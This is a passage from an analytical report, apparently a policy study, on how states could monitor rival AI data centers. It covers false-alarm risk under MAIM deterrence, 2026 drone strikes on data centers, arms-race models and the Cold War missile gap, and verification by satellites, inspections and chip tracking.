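A small example shows how common these errors could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a bid for dominance. If it does, monitoring raises an alarm 80% of the time. If it doesn't, monitoring still raises an alarm 10% of the time. Over 1,000 such years, the results would be:

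| | Bid | No bid |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, would be real. Years without a bid are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms, even though the system is right most of the time. If the years were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a decade would be 63%. If two states watched each other with equally fallible systems, the chance that at least one of them would have a false alarm in that decade would be 86%.

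The government could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose this cut the false alarm rate to 2% a year, but the government caught only half of the real bids. False alarms would fall from 95 to 19, and 57% of alarms would be real, but missed bids would rise from 10 to 25.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The signs visible from outside an operating site could be even less useful than in the example. If heavy electricity use is equally likely with and without a bid, seeing it leaves the probability of a bid at 5%.

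Whether to attack after an alarm depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the bid is real, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *M* the harm from a successful bid and *F* the harm from attacking, including retaliation and the risk of war. Attacking then looks worthwhile if:

*p* × *s* × *M* > *F*

If leaders consider a successful bid ten times as harmful as an attack, and are sure the attack would work, they should attack whenever *p* is above 10%. The threshold rises to 20% if the attack would work half the time, and to 40% if it would work a quarter of the time. With the first alarm system, leaders who thought their attack had at least an even chance of working would act on a 30% probability, and seven in ten of their attacks would be mistakes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the possible outcome a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

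Arnold thinks fear of the other side's mistakes would make this worse. A government that expected its rival to attack on weak evidence might attack first, and the rival could reason the same way.

The escalation ladder is meant to keep such mistakes from becoming wars. If the first attack is a small act of cyber sabotage, a false alarm does less damage, but that also makes an attack worthwhile on weaker evidence. If mistaken sabotage did a tenth of the damage, and sabotage had a one in four chance of working, the threshold would be 4%, below the 5% chance of a bid before any alarm. The government would then have reason to sabotage its rival all the time, much as the players did in the exercises Abecassis describes. Whether that was stable would depend on how much sabotage each side would tolerate.

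A second source of information would help more, provided its errors were independent of the first source's. If a spy or inspector with the same error rates confirmed an alarm, the probability of a real bid would rise from 30% to 77%. But requiring confirmation would leave 18 of the 50 real bids unconfirmed, including the 10 that raised no alarm. Another satellite image of the same building would add much less, because whatever misled analysts in the first image would probably still be there.

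### Whether the threat would stop a project

Even with better monitoring, the threat of sabotage might not work. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state gains little by giving up its AI program to avoid sabotage, because it loses the program either way. Abecassis adds that delay is a weak punishment if the prize is world dominance. A stronger threat would have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would greatly increase the risk of war.

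Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop every project. If states threatened sabotage mainly over recursion, a developer might choose a less dangerous method. A state that continued anyway would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate or allow inspections would reveal its intentions. They don't expect a state facing such a response to pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

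Delaney tries to quantify the disagreement, taking China as the state that might sabotage an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage, and, if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The estimates are his own judgments, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, although he notes that China's willingness to attack would depend on how it expected the United States to respond.

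Mazarr disputes the assumption of a sudden threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one state gains complete dominance. If he is right, missing one training run would be less dangerous than MAIM assumes, but observers would have no clear event to look for.

### Later proposals

Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, gather as much intelligence as possible, and make itself harder to disable.

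Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI programs, but also to hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each country would find it harder to monitor the other. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat extensive hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as a sign of belligerence. An analyst who found a new underground data center would therefore need to know why its owner had built it, which a satellite image couldn't show.

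*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's critique of MAIM, and David Frelinger want to make the AI ecosystem robust enough to deter conflict while letting American development continue. Under such a strategy, overestimating a rival's progress might lead to more spending on defence, whereas under MAIM it could lead to an attack.

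Another 2026 proposal, summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, combines deterrence through a "Multi-Sovereign MAIM" with centralized international control of computing resources. That control would require far more cooperation than the original MAIM, which states could begin with their own spies and satellites.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

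On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, as Amazon confirmed in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Iran said it had targeted Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the largest. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

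In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes these strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Ukraine then struck another site, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) treats the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

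These attacks leave little doubt that data centers are physically vulnerable. At the AWS sites, the strikes damaged equipment, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. AWS said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites. But most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI developer could likewise restore a finished model elsewhere, so destroying a data center removes computing power but not necessarily the model.

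The Russian targets were small by the standards of frontier AI. The 63 MW campus in Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* calls Russia's largest data center, has less than a tenth of Abilene's power. The Yandex sites held three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, two generations older than Nvidia's Blackwell. Restrictions on chip sales will make even these hard for Russia to replace, but Mint considers the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

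The attackers were also close to their targets and already at war. Iran lies across the Gulf from the Emirates and Ukraine borders Russia, while an American or Chinese attacker would have to reach across the Pacific and risk starting a war with a nuclear-armed state. The strikes are therefore weak evidence against RAND's claim that neither the United States nor China could disable the other's AI industry with conventional weapons.

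These attacks are even weaker evidence that MAIM would deter anyone. The sites supported cloud and internet services, and nobody attacked them to stop a superintelligence project. A government abandoning or slowing such a project because it feared sabotage would be evidence of deterrence. In its war with Ukraine, Russia attacked data centers despite the prospect of retaliation.

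## Whether seeing a rival calms a race or speeds it up

A government may watch a rival's data centers only to learn how hard it has to compete, with no plan to sabotage them. What it learns could lead it to slow down or speed up.

People who expect monitoring to calm a race argue that a government without information plans for the worst. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes him to show how uncertainty about a rival can push a country into taking risks. On this view, satellite images reassure a government when they show that its rival has fewer or emptier data centers than it had feared.

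Others expect monitoring to speed up a race, because accurate information can be alarming. A country may learn that it is far behind and speed up, or look for another way to hurt its rival. It may also learn that the two are nearly level, so that being slightly less cautious would decide who wins. Images that reveal a rival's capacity also show an attacker where to aim. The American "missile gap" gives some support to both views.

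### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. The first two Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. American intelligence agencies judged that the missile program had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis, according to a history by the CIA (1975). They knew very little about how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying, so their forecasts varied widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the 1960 forecasts in the first three rows below.

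| Forecast or estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| National estimate, 21 September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, 21 September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

US intelligence agencies quickly lowered their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers in September 1961. On 6 September, the CIA's acting director, General Cabell, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the official estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". Views within the agencies still ranged from "a few" to 125. On 21 September, the agencies issued the lower estimate, which is reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

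Over the previous three months, analysts had positively identified three missile complexes, all still under construction. They recognized the paired launch pads because they closely resembled a pair at the Soviet test range. They also found that many suspected sites had no missiles. The agencies believed they had good coverage of just over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and their highest estimate allowed for a few missed complexes.

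The Air Force dissented partly because, it argued, Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" implied a substantial missile force. But the Soviet Union was using its behaviour to create exactly that impression. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true Soviet total in 1961 at four missiles, so even the new estimate was too high, though its forecast was better. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the agencies counted 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963, less than half the number the Air Force had forecast for that summer.

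Corona, the first American program to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, deserves much but not all of the credit for making the missile estimates credible. Gresham, a military historian, attributes their credibility to "CORONA and other Intelligence sources." The CIA's history credits human spies and intercepted communications as well as photographs. For example, a clandestine source had reported that Soviet leaders wanted a less bulky missile, which helped analysts explain why the Soviets had deployed so few of the first type.

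### What the correction did not stop

*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that reconnaissance satellites ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War. That doesn't mean they ended the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built over 95% of that force after learning that it was ahead. They attribute the buildup to the earlier mistake about who was ahead. That mistake may explain how the program began, and missiles ordered before September 1961 would have taken time to arrive, but it can't fully explain why the program continued.

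The Soviet Union already knew how few missiles it had, but its bluff no longer worked. In 1962 it secretly put medium-range missiles in Cuba, which historians commonly explain partly as a quick way to make up for having so few ICBMs. The following March, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) described the Soviet Union as unwilling to accept strategic inferiority. It reported no evidence that Moscow was trying to match American numbers, and predicted that Moscow would offset them "by other means". All 18 Soviet missile complexes that US intelligence agencies had identified by October 1963 dated from before December 1961. This evidence suggests that the Soviet Union looked for alternatives more than it rushed to build new sites.

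The September 1961 estimate also described the new complexes as "highly vulnerable to attack". Neighbouring pairs of pads were only three or four nautical miles apart and had no protection from a nearby explosion. The intelligence work that calmed Washington's fears had also produced a list of targets. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had about 20 launchers in hardened silos.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

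Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a mathematical model to ask how information affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = capability − safety

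The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *E*, where *E* is the enmity between teams. When *E* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, and how much this helps a weak team depends on the maximum capability µ. A weak team that drops all precautions can match a careful strong team if µ is 1, but usually can't if µ is 4.

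Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by 0.2. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *E*) × *s*, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it cuts its own safety just enough to overtake, it can expect about *s* − 0.2. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as:

(1 − *E*) × *s* ≥ *s* − 0.2, or *s* ≤ 0.2 ÷ *E*

At an enmity of 1, the leader therefore can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without risking a loss, and at that level the chance of disaster is 80%. If its lead were 1 or more, it could take every precaution and still win.

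Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability, and another in which no team knows even that. Their formulas for two teams give the following chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
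| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Real governments know something about their own programs, so the comparison between the last two columns is more relevant to monitoring.

Knowing the rival's capability increases the danger in four of the six rows, and the third row shows why. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2. Such a team can win only if both teams are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. When both capabilities are known, the leader cuts corners whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens 44% of the time.

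In the fourth row, where enmity is moderate and recklessness matters a lot, public information is safer. A team that knows it is weak but can't see its rival takes risks out of fear, and seeing the rival would show that some of those risks are unnecessary.

The model assumes that public information is correct, but satellite estimates are often wrong. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a true gap of 0.5, a leader that knows the gap chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader underestimates its lead as 0.2, it cuts safety to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. If it overestimates its lead as 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. A laggard who knows the true gap can then win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster is about 70%. An error in either direction makes this race more dangerous, which is a reason to publish estimates with their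 uncertainty.

### When luck also decides who wins

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is:

exp(*m* × own score) ÷ [exp(*m* × own score) + exp(*m* × rival's score)]

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

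Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck affects who wins. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, this knowledge made the race more dangerous when *m* was above 6, where luck matters less, and safer when *m* was below 6. At 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. A near-tie is dangerous because each side can gain so much by cutting a corner, and luck reduces that gain most when the two are close. The value of 6 applies only to this simulation, but the assumption about luck explains most of the disagreement between the two papers.

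Decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident researchers sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, American spending was rising fast, and the race had become more decisive.

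The same question matters for AI data centers. If more computing power reliably produces better AI, a satellite image is a good guide to a rival's capability, but the race is probably also decisive. If progress depends more on new ideas, luck can matter more, and the image is a weaker guide to who is ahead. Monitoring therefore works best when, according to these models, information is most likely to be dangerous.

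Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their predictions with four historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik when it and the United States were close in the race, and the United States sped up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. Most countries could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The researchers use the ICBM buildup as an example of secrecy and an apparently large gap leading to dangerous behaviour. The cases don't test the predictions, because the researchers chose them to fit the four combinations of secrecy and distance, and the missile buildup after 1961 fits poorly.

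### Spy satellites and military disputes

The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke combined new data on which countries owned reconnaissance satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. According to their summary for the Lowy Institute, countries with satellites were less likely to be the target of an attack in a major dispute, even after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They don't give the size of the effect in the summary.

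Early and Gartzke think satellites reduce the risk of war by making surprise attacks harder. Unlike a human spy, a satellite remains useful after the other side knows about it, so a potential attacker can know it is being watched. A defender that doesn't fear surprise also has less reason to strike first. Satellites also help attackers, but Early and Gartzke argue that when both sides know about a military advantage, it leads to concessions more often than to war.

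The countries that owned satellites tended to be rich and powerful, and most of the early owners had nuclear weapons, which deter attacks with or without satellites. A statistical analysis can only partly separate the effect of satellites from the effects of wealth, power and nuclear weapons, particularly when few countries owned satellites for much of the period.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows that losing surprise does not always stop an attack. Satellites recorded the buildup for months, and Moscow used the visible threat to make demands of NATO before invading anyway. Early and Gartzke, writing for 360info, accept that deterrence failed but add that the published images may have made the international response faster and larger.

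The study's finding applies to AI mainly through attacks on data centers. A state preparing to bomb a rival's sites would have to move aircraft or ships that satellites can see, while hackers could prepare to sabotage a training run without any such movement. Because the study measured attacks, it can't show whether countries that watched each other spent less on arms. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, avoided attacking each other while each built thousands of nuclear weapons.

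### Transparency that exposes a state to attack

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the information needed to verify a deal may also help one side defeat the other. A state agrees to limit its arms only if it expects to catch the other side cheating. But an inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the inspecting side gains too much from what it sees, no level of openness is acceptable to both sides.

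In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and the success immediately becomes known. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. The chance that the cheater is caught, and loses the rewards of the deal, is therefore:

λ + τ × (1 − λ)

If λ is 10%, raising the chance of detection τ from 20% to 80% raises the total from 28% to 82%, which makes the threat of losing the deal almost three times as strong. However, opening up to monitoring can reduce how well the watched state would do in a war. A deal is possible only if monitoring can deter cheating without weakening the watched state too much.

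Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no weapons program to hide, but the obstruction sustained suspicion. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections that could have revealed Britain's military weaknesses, and Britain resisted them. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

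Like a battleship, a large AI data center is visible to rivals. Satellites can count its cooling units without the owner's permission, so a state that agreed to limit its largest sites would reveal little that its rival couldn't already see. But satellites can't observe the training methods used inside, and access good enough to check those methods might also let a rival copy them.

This comparison is limited because Coe and Vaynman are mainly concerned with what a state reveals by agreeing to monitoring, while a data center's location and cooling plant are exposed without any agreement. American bases were exposed in the same way in Chinese companies' satellite images in 2026. An owner who fears an attack may bury or scatter its equipment, which would make a limit harder to verify. MAIM would make that reaction more likely because it deliberately relies on data centers staying vulnerable.

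### Many racers and an uneven lead

By public estimates, the United States has far more computing power than China. Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest in China, has an estimated 5.5% of the computing power of Colossus 2. In the models, when the gap is that large, the leader should be able to take precautions and the laggard should see no point in cutting corners.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of how states decide to use risky technologies, finds that a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry waits until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, say that a larger gap can make a race more dangerous when enmity is high. A government that expected to lose its independence if its rival won would have little reason to be careful.

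A country can also be further behind in computing power than in capability, as officials in Washington learned from DeepSeek-R1. An American government that relied on satellite images might think it had time for precautions when it didn't. Chinese officials, who know what their own models can do and can read American permits, might judge the race more accurately. This is the dangerous case in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader overestimates its lead and the laggard knows the real gap.

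Both papers treat each racer as a single decision-maker, but American companies also compete with each other. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's table have five different chip owners, all American. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that more competitors could make a race more dangerous. With µ at 4, an enmity of 1 and capabilities known to every team, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 45%. If teams know only their own capabilities, it rises from 8% to 33%. In this example, adding three teams increases the danger more than letting two teams see each other's capabilities does.

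Companies may be less hostile than the example assumes, because losing to a careful competitor is still better for a company than a disaster. But they already learn a lot about each other from released models, shared suppliers and employees who change jobs. Proof that China was far behind would remove one argument for hurrying, but each company would still worry about the American rival next to it in the table.

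In the basic form of both models, it is also true that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues then consider a race in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Safety falls because each side benefits less from its own precautions when the other's recklessness can still cause a disaster. AI companies all test and release systems during the race, so this version is probably closer to their situation.

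### Reactions to published images

Published images have changed decisions about AI data centers when someone had the authority to act on them. After an aerial photograph showed extra gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, the company began to remove them. The photograph mattered because Memphis residents could complain to a regulator with a rule to enforce. But the residents were concerned about air pollution, and their case doesn't show how Beijing would react to a new estimate of American computing power.

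The effect of correcting an exaggeration may also be brief. Epoch AI's rebuttal of Elon Musk's claim that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt could have reassured a rival in January 2026, but the site's estimated facility power exceeded a gigawatt by mid-June, only five months later.

Nuclear monitoring is a closer parallel to governments watching each other. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute used open sources to find a North Korean missile factory, and Ulrich and colleagues say the institute's studies have influenced the policy debate on proliferation. They add that a government can share such work with allies and even adversaries without revealing classified sources. An American official could show a Chinese counterpart a commercial image of a half-finished building and discuss what it meant.

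The same openness lets mistakes spread. Ulrich and colleagues warn that small organizations may misread images, and that governments have to sort through competing claims. Epoch AI's analysts recognized that their first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site was implausible, but a less careful group might have published a similar mistake about a Chinese site. In a tense period, politicians who wanted a faster program could have cited the estimate before anyone found the error.

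### When each effect should dominate

Monitoring is most likely to calm a race when a government has been overestimating its rival and is racing mainly because of that rival. The government must also be willing to believe the lower estimate. In September 1961 most American intelligence agencies accepted a lower estimate of Soviet long-range missiles, but the Air Force still defended one at least twice as high. If a program has other sources of support, such as companies competing for customers, correcting the estimate may not slow it.

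A large, visible lead should calm a race when hostility is moderate and neither side expects the winner to use its advantage for conquest. It may also help the two sides bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, the pact works only for gaps of certain sizes, so negotiators would need to know roughly how large the gap was. When hostility is greater, a large, visible lead gives the laggard a reason to gamble or attack.

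Observation is most likely to speed up a race when it reveals a near-tie and extra computing power reliably produces better AI. Vulnerable sites add to the danger because each side can also see that a few strikes might decide the contest. Hardening the sites would reduce the temptation to strike, but it would leave both governments with worse information.

Public estimates currently put China well behind the United States in computing power. These estimates give Washington little reason to hurry because of China, but they give Beijing a strong reason to look for ways around the gap, through more efficient models, stockpiled chips or sabotage. If Chinese chip production caught up, satellites would show the gap closing as new data centers were built. The United States would then see Chinese capacity most clearly when, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is most tempted to give up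 its precautions.

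## Watching alone compared with cooperative reporting and inspection

A government can photograph a rival's data centers and estimate their power use without the rival's consent. With consent, it could also receive lists of sites and chips, send inspectors, or rely on chips that record the computations they run. Outside monitoring could replace some of this cooperation, but for the rest it can only check what the rival reports.

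*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the permission they need. Five need no permission from the state under suspicion: remote sensing (which includes satellite images), energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden use, depend on features that manufacturers would have to build into chips.

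In the table below, "use" is how much computing a site does and "purpose" is what the computing is for.

| Method | Location | Capacity | Use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Most large sites, if analysts know roughly where to look | Power within a factor of about 1.4, or perhaps 2 in China | Often whether a building is running | Almost nothing |
| Energy data | Only if the records separate the site from other customers | A minimum, from the highest load | Good, from a meter on the site's own supply | Weak hints from changes in load |
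| Declarations | Whatever the state admits | Exact chip models and numbers, if true | Whatever the state reports | A claim without proof |
| On-site inspection | Confirms declared sites and can test suspicions about others | A count of the chips | Meters and activity logs | Good only with access to logs, code or staff |
| Chip-level measures | The approximate location of each equipped chip | A count of equipped chips | Detailed records | Potentially the best evidence, but largely untested |

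Satellites could largely replace declarations of where the biggest data centers are and how far along their construction is. They can check a rival's declarations of chip numbers and activity, but not replace them. To find out what a data center is being used for, a government without a spy inside needs inspections or chip records, and either one requires the rival's agreement.

### Checking a declaration from outside

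Suppose a government declares 50,000 H100e at a site where foreign analysts estimate 300 MW of IT power. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the true figure is 214 MW. Even if the site had as little computing power per megawatt as Huawei's Horinger campus, it could support 102,000 H100e, about twice the declared number. The analysts would have good reason to ask for an explanation, but they couldn't prove the declaration false, because half the racks might be empty.

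If the government had declared 150,000 H100e, the images would have been little help. The same 300 MW estimate is consistent with anything from 102,000 to about 520,000 H100e, depending on the error in the power estimate and on whether the chips perform like those at Horinger or those at Stargate Abilene.

A truthful declaration would also make the images more informative. If the analysts knew that the racks held Huawei's Ascend 910C, they could use the ratio Epoch AI assumes for that chip at the VNET site, and the range would narrow to 119,000 to 234,000 H100e. Exact figures for a few Chinese sites would let them correct their cooling model for other sites of the same design. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could improve remote sensing if the parties exchanged data and promised not to interfere with satellites.

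A state that leaves a 200 MW site off its declaration risks being caught giving false information, and an observer who finds the site will doubt the other entries too. Today, without declarations, the same discovery would show only that the state had built a data center.

### Where three verification papers put satellites

Wasil and colleagues give satellites the most prominence. They consider infrared images particularly promising because AI chips produce heat that is hard to mask. That is too optimistic for measuring a site, because little of the heat leaves through the roof. Their own list of ways to evade detection includes putting a data center underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water.

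Wasil and colleagues also propose estimating how many operations a site has performed from its energy use. The estimate depends heavily on the chips. If a site's computers use 72,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, the estimate is 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations using Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to IT power, but 9.8 × 10²⁵ using Horinger's. Under a treaty that limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the same meter reading could indicate a possible violation at Colossus 2 but not at Horinger. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements might detect only large violations.

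Because every method has gaps, Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods whose weaknesses don't coincide. Combining methods helps less when one precaution defeats several of them. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching a covert site, together they would catch it 78% of the time. If putting the site underground completely defeated one method, the figure would fall to 64%, and if it defeated two, to 40%. Wasil and colleagues conclude that methods requiring no access are a valuable start but are limited in identifying software violations and concerted efforts at concealment.

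Scher and Thiergart give satellites a smaller role. They consider three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and checking tests of finished models. Satellites help mainly with locating chips, and even for that they are secondary to chip tracking. Inspectors could start tracking chips at once by counting them and installing security cameras to make sure that none left the building.

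Later, chips could report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer, and timing replies to several servers would narrow down its position. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location by answering from a different machine.

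For the second goal, one of their most promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Each group might have 128 chips, with fast links between them and a very slow link to the outside. Suppose the outside link carried one gigabit per second. Text would pass easily, because a word takes only a few bytes. But the 2-terabyte exchange in the earlier example of distributed training would take 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours. Even if the groups exchanged results only once every 2,000 seconds of calculation, the chips would spend almost 90% of the time waiting.

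A group of 128 H100s could still train a model alone, but running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, it would perform only about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a six-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer might compress the data that groups exchange to get around the limit, so negotiators would have to set it with a margin. Inspectors would also need regular access to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

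Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. They acknowledge that most of the approaches they describe need years of research, and their analysis assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperation.

Baker and colleagues put satellites furthest from the center. They split verification into four tasks:

1. confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed
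2. confirm that declared models, data and code have the required properties
3. account for all the computing at known data centers
4. make sure that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips

Satellites are useful mainly for the fourth. The six main layers of Baker and colleagues' scheme are the whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence already mentioned, plus security features inside chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters inside the data center. Of these, only national intelligence might work without the rival's consent, and a third country would have trouble checking its findings.

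Each layer is supposed to be able to verify compliance alone once it is fully developed. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review, and it covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips used for several months.

The three papers reach different conclusions about satellites largely because they cover different rules. Wasil and colleagues include limits on the size and number of data centers, which an observer can partly check from above. Baker and colleagues focus on rules for models, data and code, such as a requirement to test a model before widespread release, and satellite images can't show whether a developer ran the test.

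### How nuclear inspectors use satellite images

The closest working example of a system that combines satellites with reporting and inspection is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material and facilities, and inspectors measure the material, install cameras and put numbered seals on containers. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan its inspections. For example, if an image shows a new building at a declared site, inspectors can ask about it and visit it.

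In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, but inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed what appeared to be concealed nuclear waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The images helped the inspectors decide where to look, and the declaration gave them a statement to test. But the images could not show how much plutonium North Korea had. Its refusal was informative because it was obliged to allow inspections. Today it would not be unusual for a country to refuse to let foreigners into a data center.

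Counting AI chips resembles counting nuclear material in some ways. Few factories make them, and each chip can have a unique identifier. If Abilene's chips each perform like about 2.5 H100s, the campus holds roughly 400,000 chips. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% were missing, a sample of 300 positions would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Detecting a shortage of 0.1%, or 400 chips, with the same confidence would take a sample of about 3,000.

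Monitoring what the chips do is much harder than monitoring uranium:

- **Material can be weighed.** The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. Even a trillion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief can copy it without taking anything away.
- **Enrichment leaves traces.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces for tiny particles of uranium that remain long after the work has stopped. Chips that have finished a training run are physically much the same as before, so evidence of the run depends on records that the operator could delete.
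- **Nuclear fuel and bomb material are different.** Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. A data center can switch from answering users to training a model by loading different software.
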